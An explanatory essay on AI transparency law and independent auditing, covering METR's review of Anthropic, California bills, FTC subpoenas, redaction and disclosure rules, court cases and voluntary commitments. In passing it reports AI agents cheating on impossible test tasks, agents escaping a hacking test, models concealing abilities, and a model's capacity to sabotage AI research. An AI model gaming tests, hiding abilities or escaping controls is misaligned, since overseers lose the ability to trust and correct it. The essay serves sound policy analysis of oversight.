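All of this depended on companies' consent. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but METR could not require it to continue. A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, would require developers to publish a monthly breakdown of their computing resources and have it independently verified.

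### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, makes independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and requires the partner in charge to change every five years. The act also created a board that inspects the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

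An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues report that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring factory pollution is also simpler than assessing a frontier model. Still, the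 experiment is unusually direct evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report.

Illinois's audit requirement and the White House accord both follow the older pattern, in which the company hires its own auditor. The accord's six signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire theirs.

METR has avoided the problem of fees by relying mainly on donations. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers and reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free model access that they provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar conditions: evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator can need a company for things other than money. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising Anthropic's redactions. One member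 of its team also declined a job that Anthropic had offered during discussions with the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with staff of AI laboratories, that some of its people have close social ties to company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Accountants generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated, and under the same rules many METR staff might have to step aside. The objection to revocable access is the strongest, since personal integrity would not fix it. The charge of dependence fits less well with what METR published in November, which included an unflattering account of the August report and of the redactions. It is encouraging that METR could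 publish this once, but oversight shouldn't depend on the company continuing to tolerate it.

Accountants also have detailed rules that define what counts as revenue or debt, and separate rules for how to audit accounts, while AI auditors have neither. A company's own safety framework can serve as a standard, but then the company with the vaguest framework will have the easiest audit. The state would have to set some minimum requirements for compliance audits to mean the same thing at different companies.

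Few people could also do this work. METR lists 27 technical staff, while a permanent team of five at each of six companies would take 30. Accounting firms and security companies can supply people to examine records and test networks, and Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Far fewer people can judge whether a model concealed its abilities during a test, and the developers are trying to hire them too. A law could start with claims that ordinary auditors can check, such as those about dates, logs, computation and the number of tests, and leave the harder judgements to a small specialist team.

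### California's state-assigned evaluators

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that state-assigned evaluators would independently oversee large frontier developers. Developers would also have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services, which can do little more than receive incident reports under SB 53, could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

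In the commentary *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. It would also lower the computation threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author.

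American bank regulators set a precedent by stationing examiners inside the largest banks. An evaluator with a legal right to be inside Anthropic could have held the company to the computation check that METR lost, provided that the final text lets evaluators insist on particular evidence. Whoever can suspend a model also has a reason to read the evaluators' reports.

The lower threshold would cover more developers when qualified evaluators are scarcest, so the state may have to begin with the companies that have the most capable models. Congress could also stop the scheme. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

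### Subpoenas

A government that already suspects wrongdoing can demand documents without a new law. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

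Investigators can use subpoenas to question the staff and obtain the internal records listed in the table's last row, and a company that ignores a subpoena can be taken to court. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, but it can't do the same with a subpoena from the FTC. Reporting laws also help such investigations, because once a developer has published a statement about its safeguards, investigators can compare it with internal messages to assess whether it deceived customers.

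But investigators have to know what to ask for. An investigator who had never heard of the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face breach would probably not have requested records about it. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to dangers that arise inside a company before it sells anything. An investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, so it can punish a false report more easily than it can prevent the harm. Investigations suit rare, serious cases, while routine sampling by auditors makes ordinary reports more reliable.

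### Cost, leaks and capture

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's work. At an assumed $500,000 a year per evaluator, including overheads, that comes to roughly $265,000. A permanent team of five would cost $2.5 million a year, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company just over SB 53's $500 million line and about 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. The company's own staff would also have to spend time answering questions, which could delay a release. The money is trivial for the large developers, but a smaller company might reasonably get a lighter check, such as a review of a few sampled claims each year.

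Companies have more reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who works at several laboratories learns secrets that each would want to know about the others, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at its expense. In May someone probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither intruder obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

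METR limits the damage that any one leak could do. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying (METR, 2026). They refer to it by a codename. Casper and colleagues proposed the more basic protection of letting auditors work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, so that they can run tests on the weights without taking a copy. Evaluators can check logs and training records in the same way. Preventing them from disclosing what they remember is harder and would require contracts or criminal penalties.

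The word "capture" covers two complaints. One, often made by critics of AI regulation, is that large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is persuasive when applied to evaluators, because a start-up below the threshold would not have to accommodate them.

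The other complaint is that evaluators who spend every day inside a company come to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks and found that its staff often deferred to the banks they examined. State appointment would not have prevented this, because those examiners already worked for a public body.

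California could rotate its evaluators between companies and bar them from working for a developer for a year or two after examining it. It could also adopt Gujarat's rechecks by having a second team repeat a random share of the work. Cotra adds that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell the tough ones from the friendly ones. Anthropic's redactions removed much of the material outsiders would have needed to judge METR this way, so the second team must be able to see any evidence withheld from the public.

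## Deciding who may see the reports

So far, the company has usually decided which evidence only evaluators may read, as when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. A legislature can instead specify who receives each piece of information: the public, a regulator in confidence, a security agency, vetted researchers or other developers. A single test can produce information for several of these groups. In the virus example, it is safe to publish the figure of 30 in 1,000 but not the 30 requests that worked.

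### Tiered reporting

The idea of giving different readers different information about frontier AI comes largely from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Under the paper's scheme, only governments would receive details of how a company trains and uses its models, such as the architecture, data and computation behind a current training run. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, accident and near-miss reports, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards.

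Other developers would get this information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join. An incident report would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's design and training methods. For example, OpenAI found that impossible test tasks encouraged its agents to cheat. A competitor could use that lesson without learning how to build a better model. Developers already share some safety work voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

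The scheme includes no reports written for the public. California's later law, by contrast, makes safety frameworks and model reports public. Kolt worked on the scheme at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors and would have had to file reports under it.

Some facts belong in two tiers. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a product improvement. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and offer lists of examples instead of a strict definition. A statute could send doubtful items to the regulator first and let it decide who else should see them.

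They also want any government body that receives reports to be able to keep them secure, understand them, act on them and remain independent. Few agencies meet all four conditions. Security agencies are good at keeping secrets, but they may want to exploit a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years. Someone then stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and criminals used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

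If a company selects the independent experts who see its reports, it could choose friendly ones. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for avoiding this. National regulators vet researchers who want data from the largest online platforms, and the platforms must then provide it to those approved.

### Reasons for withholding information

Companies that want to keep information in a report confidential most often cite trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, so a regulator can ask what a competitor would gain from learning it. Details of how a company built a training dataset could save a competitor months of work. Revealing how many days outside testers had with a model might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't give a competitor that kind of advantage. Even a genuine trade secret is seldom a reason to keep something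 from a regulator. Drug makers give the US Food and Drug Administration their manufacturing methods, and the agency keeps them confidential.

The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to restrict the reports, because it can justify limiting access even within government. That risk depends on whether defenders can act before attackers do. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker privately and publish after about 90 days, by which time most users should have a fix. A prompt that gets a model to help with a virus doesn't become safe to publish after a set period, unless the developer can reliably block it in every model that might answer.

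Anthropic's third stated reason for redacting METR's assessment was that the evidence could speed up other developers. Losing a trade secret mainly hurts its owner, but a faster race could endanger everyone if safety work can't keep up. A company that raises this concern is also protecting its own lead, so someone without a commercial interest should decide whether it justifies a redaction. It doesn't justify hiding how often a safeguard failed.

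Companies may also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some reports before other developers and experts see them, though they recognise that readers may guess. For example, anyone reading about agents that escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 would know that the company was OpenAI. Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, so that a victim like Hugging Face could still sue over the damage.

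### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet's security relies on cryptography built on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knew, too hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from the product can take impossibly long. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not specify which methods were affected.

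The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. They had expected moving their own systems to take several more years, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027.

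They were right to withhold the methods. A software company can often repair a faulty program within days, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption requires banks, browsers and phone makers everywhere to adopt a different system. Anyone who had recorded encrypted messages could also use the published methods to decrypt them later, so some of the harm would be permanent.

The public could act on the advice it received. A hospital, for example, can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works, but it can't tell which systems to replace first without the names of the affected methods. The government's own notices made the urgency harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems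 protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a statement finding no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but still some way off. Even so, officials who withhold the evidence should at least agree on how urgent the danger is.

The companies have a weaker case for hiding the timelines from everyone. The dates would show how long each company waited before reporting, and so whether it acted "promptly", as the companies claim. Publishing the dates might help a foreign laboratory work out which generation of models could make the same discovery, but an independent inspector could check the dates in confidence.

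In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so cryptographers could study the attacks without putting users at risk. A disclosure rule could make the same distinction and allow publication when nobody's security depends on the weakness staying secret.

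Under Kolt and colleagues' lists, evidence that a model can break cryptography would have gone to participating developers and outside experts as well as governments. That would probably have been too many people in December. An agency should therefore be able to restrict who sees a particular finding, as long as it records why and sets a date to review the decision. SB 53 would not have required either company to report the discoveries as incidents, because they had injured nobody and no model had deceived its developer.

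### What California keeps confidential

Developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish under SB 53. The act requires a redaction to be necessary, and LexBlog reports that developers must keep the unredacted records for at least five years. They don't have to file those records with the state. Suppose a developer redacts a sentence as a trade secret when it reveals that outside testers had eight days instead of the promised ten. An investigator could demand the original, but would first need a reason to suspect the redaction. Requiring developers to file both versions on the same day would let an official check a few redactions at random.

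California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read those summaries.

The exemptions have sensible purposes. An incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a whistleblower's report could reveal who wrote it. Companies may also describe their failures more candidly if competitors can't immediately request the reports. But the exemptions cover entire documents, including harmless details such as the date of an incident. A narrower rule could let the office remove the dangerous passages and release the rest once the company has fixed the problem.

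Before the office passes an incident report to anyone else in government, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. It doesn't have to pass on any particular report, so even elected officials might see only the yearly summary.

That summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The act doesn't specify any figures, so a single total might be enough, and it requires no equivalent summary of the reports on internal use. More useful figures would include:

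- how many reports the office received, by type of incident
- how many it decided fell below the legal threshold
- how long companies took to discover each incident and then report it
- how many incidents involved models that were not yet public

These figures would make a total of zero easier to interpret. If the office had received eight reports and rejected them all, legislators could ask whether the threshold was too high. If it had received none, they could ask whether companies were looking for incidents.

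### Free speech and compelled disclosure

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people or companies and to make them speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
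| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden; most laws survive |

Much therefore depends on whether judges regard a report as commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X, formerly Twitter, challenged a California law that made platforms report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The company sued in September 2023, and the trial court refused to block the law that December, according to Tech Policy Press' *X v. Bonta*.

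In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X. It suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. But this law also made them address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", so the court treated the reports as non-commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The parties settled in February 2025.

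The same court blocked a requirement that businesses report on the risks their online services posed to children, because it made them give opinions about harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the state in confidence, so keeping a report from the public does not by itself solve the constitutional problem.

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks probably violated the First Amendment.

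SB 53 requires both kinds of information. A model's release date is a fact, while a summary of catastrophic risk is closer to the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could answer that developers only have to summarise assessments they have already made. It could add that the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and other severe harm, which are less politically divisive than hate speech. This defence is reasonable, but a cautious drafter would not rely on it alone.

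### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, California's training-data law, in a case that could affect many other disclosure rules. In its request for an injunction, xAI (2026) argued that the law compels speech, is unconstitutionally vague, and takes the company's property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers.

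Legislators who weaken a disclosure duty to satisfy its opponents may make the law easier to challenge. The novelist learned almost nothing from OpenAI's five paragraphs, and a company could use results like that to argue that the law burdens speech without informing anyone.

Vague purposes can also cause trouble in court, and a bill with a single stated purpose would give its opponents less to quote. xAI quoted a passage about exposing biased data as evidence that California wanted to influence the views of xAI's models. Bernal rejected this because the passage came from the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill, not from the law itself.

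The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified a specific secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that a company must describe its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions.

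The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is difficult for California because the law's list of 12 topics is not exhaustive.

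Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concerns that a broad victory for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the federal courts in those two states, though companies could cite it there. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to favour California. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech organisation, also supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

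Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect those facts to a product where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Exact figures would therefore help the state in court as well as help auditors. If a company had to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it could more easily challenge that duty as compelled opinion.

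### The secret federal framework

People can trust confidential reporting more easily if they know what rules the government follows. The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

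The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month the government released 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little. In early November, The Information reported that the administration had refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

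The government withheld all 30 records it found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 46 pages of messages to AI companies about the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice, among other grounds.

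It may have good reason to protect the partners' names, which it says came from confidential customer lists. It has a weaker case for withholding the entire framework. A tax authority publishes its rules while keeping each person's return private, and an AI agency could likewise publish its procedures while protecting companies' submissions. If some tests would be easier to cheat once companies knew about them, the agency could withhold the parts that describe those tests.

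The lawsuit did produce one useful document, an index that lists the date, length and type of each withheld record, and the legal reason for withholding it. Without the index, the public would not know that the framework is only seven pages long. If developers published a standard index like this, their redactions under SB 53 would be easier to compare. Agencies that receive the reports could publish one too.

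### Matching information to readers

The table suggests a starting point for each kind of information. Courts and investigators would keep their usual powers to demand more.

| Information | What the public sees | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everything except details that would help thieves or attackers | Regulator: the full version |
| Test results | Numbers of attempts and successes, and the test conditions | Regulator and vetted researchers: questions and logs |
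| Requests that produced dangerous help | How many there were | Regulator, security agencies and a few vetted specialists: the requests |
| Training data | Main sources and sizes | Rightsholders: whether it includes their work; auditors: the data |
| Training methods and pace of research | A general account and an index of what is missing | Regulator and its evaluators: the evidence |
| Internal use of models | Yearly totals | Regulator: each company's answers |
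| Incidents | A notice once the danger has passed | Victim: an immediate warning; regulator: the full report; other developers: causes and fixes |
| Weaknesses in widely used systems | What to replace and how urgently | Security agencies and the people who must fix them: technical details |
| Whistleblowers' reports | Yearly totals | Investigators: the report and, if known, the author's identity |
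| Government testing rules | The procedures and legal basis | Participating companies: details that would make tests easier to cheat only after testing |

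## Voluntary commitments compared with binding rules

A rule about who may read the results of a safety test achieves nothing if the developer never writes them up. Developers already publish much that no law requires, and some people expect promises and public pressure to get them to publish the rest. Several years of records now show how well promises and pressure work.

### What companies disclose without a law

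The longest record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In the latest edition, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model, its risks and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing how much computation its final training run used and another for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release.

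For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
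|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

Much of the rise in disclosure in 2024 came from asking companies for information. Companies that had not disclosed information the year before released new information on about 17 of the 100 questions, on average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

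The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had changed the questions. They wrote 55 new ones, altered 36 and kept only nine. Some of the old questions had given points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies therefore averaged

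(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

The same nine had averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by six points, while the headline average fell by 17. The stricter questions may account for all of the six-point drop.

The average combines sharp improvements by IBM and Writer with declines at the other seven companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. The clearest retreat, though a small one, was by AI21 Labs. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, along with the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its newer model, which changes in the scoring cannot explain.

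IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and purchasing departments can insist on answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know before they can trust a test score.

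The index has limits as a guide for regulators. A company gets as many points for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether or not what it discloses is accurate. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers models that companies had chosen by May of that year, so it records what developers disclosed before SB 53 took effect.

### Weakened promises

Disclosing a fact is easier for a company than keeping a promise to stop work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on their conduct as well as their openness. A panel of seven experts based the grades on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

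The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and this affects the grades. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. But this finding doesn't depend on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

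The companies have a serious argument for that condition. Suppose four developers are equally close to building a dangerous model and one of them stops for six months. The other three carry on, so the dangerous model arrives at about the same time, and the company that stopped loses customers and staff. Each company could prefer that all four stop and still refuse to stop alone. This explains why the pledges failed, but it is a poor reason to rely on them. A rule that binds all four removes the disadvantage of stopping, at least within one country.

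Legal duties may also have influenced the wording of developers' frameworks. The institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds or clear authority to stop a release. Under SB 53, the public at least finds out when a developer weakens its framework.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced a set of voluntary standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump called the document "almost like a constitution" and that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed. The companies also agreed to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended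 ways".

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories accepted deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

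The accord could bring auditors into the largest developers a year before Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028. But it sets no deadline for the audits themselves. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, ask it to check one product, receive the results in 2028 and keep them private, without missing a deadline. The accord also sets no penalty for missing one. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them.

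*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had made public, so some may have protected their weights well without disclosing it. This is a weakness of the promises as well as the study, because a promise that outsiders can't check puts little pressure on the company that made it.

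### Licensing in practice

The federal government's other voluntary scheme, a framework for testing models before release, turned out to be less voluntary than its name suggests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause in the underlying order of 2 June 2026 that rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

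Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model. A company that sells to the general public cannot easily check every customer's nationality, so such a ban can make a product unavailable to everyone. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

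RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but complied.

Several organisations with different politics concluded that the framework was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary system of approval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described the framework as voluntary "in name only". They have a good case, because a licence is permission that a company needs before it can act, and in June two companies could not fully release their best models until officials agreed.

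However, the legal basis was different from that of an ordinary licence. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress did not design them for deciding which chatbots are safe. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to it has no order to contest in court.

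Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. The James Madison Institute worries about how an administration might use its position. Officials who can block a developer's revenue can ask for concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to a model's answers about politics. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. All three are easier to write into a binding law than into a framework the government keeps secret, so a company that expects officials to intervene anyway might be better off with a formal licence.

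The NYU centre notes that the June order provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Any licensing law would need such a benchmark.

### Holding a company to its own rules

California's SB 53 falls between voluntary commitments and licensing. It requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and penalises the developer for breaking it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this idea as "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules suited to its own business and the state enforces them. In their version, a public agency would first review the rules and send them back if they were too weak, a step that SB 53 omits.

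The first public test came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the special safeguards its own framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's AI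 safety law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it. Citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, though the company had no definitive way to measure it.

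Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

The system card contains evidence relevant to the dispute. A US government testing body found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively of its own accord. These results don't prove that the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, partly because the company had no settled test for it, but they do suggest that the question was open.

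OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It assumed that the model was dangerous on hacking because it could not rule the danger out, but safe on autonomy because its tests had not shown the ability. Since a test that fails to show an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, the cautious standard would have been better for both. SB 53 does not specify a standard for either.

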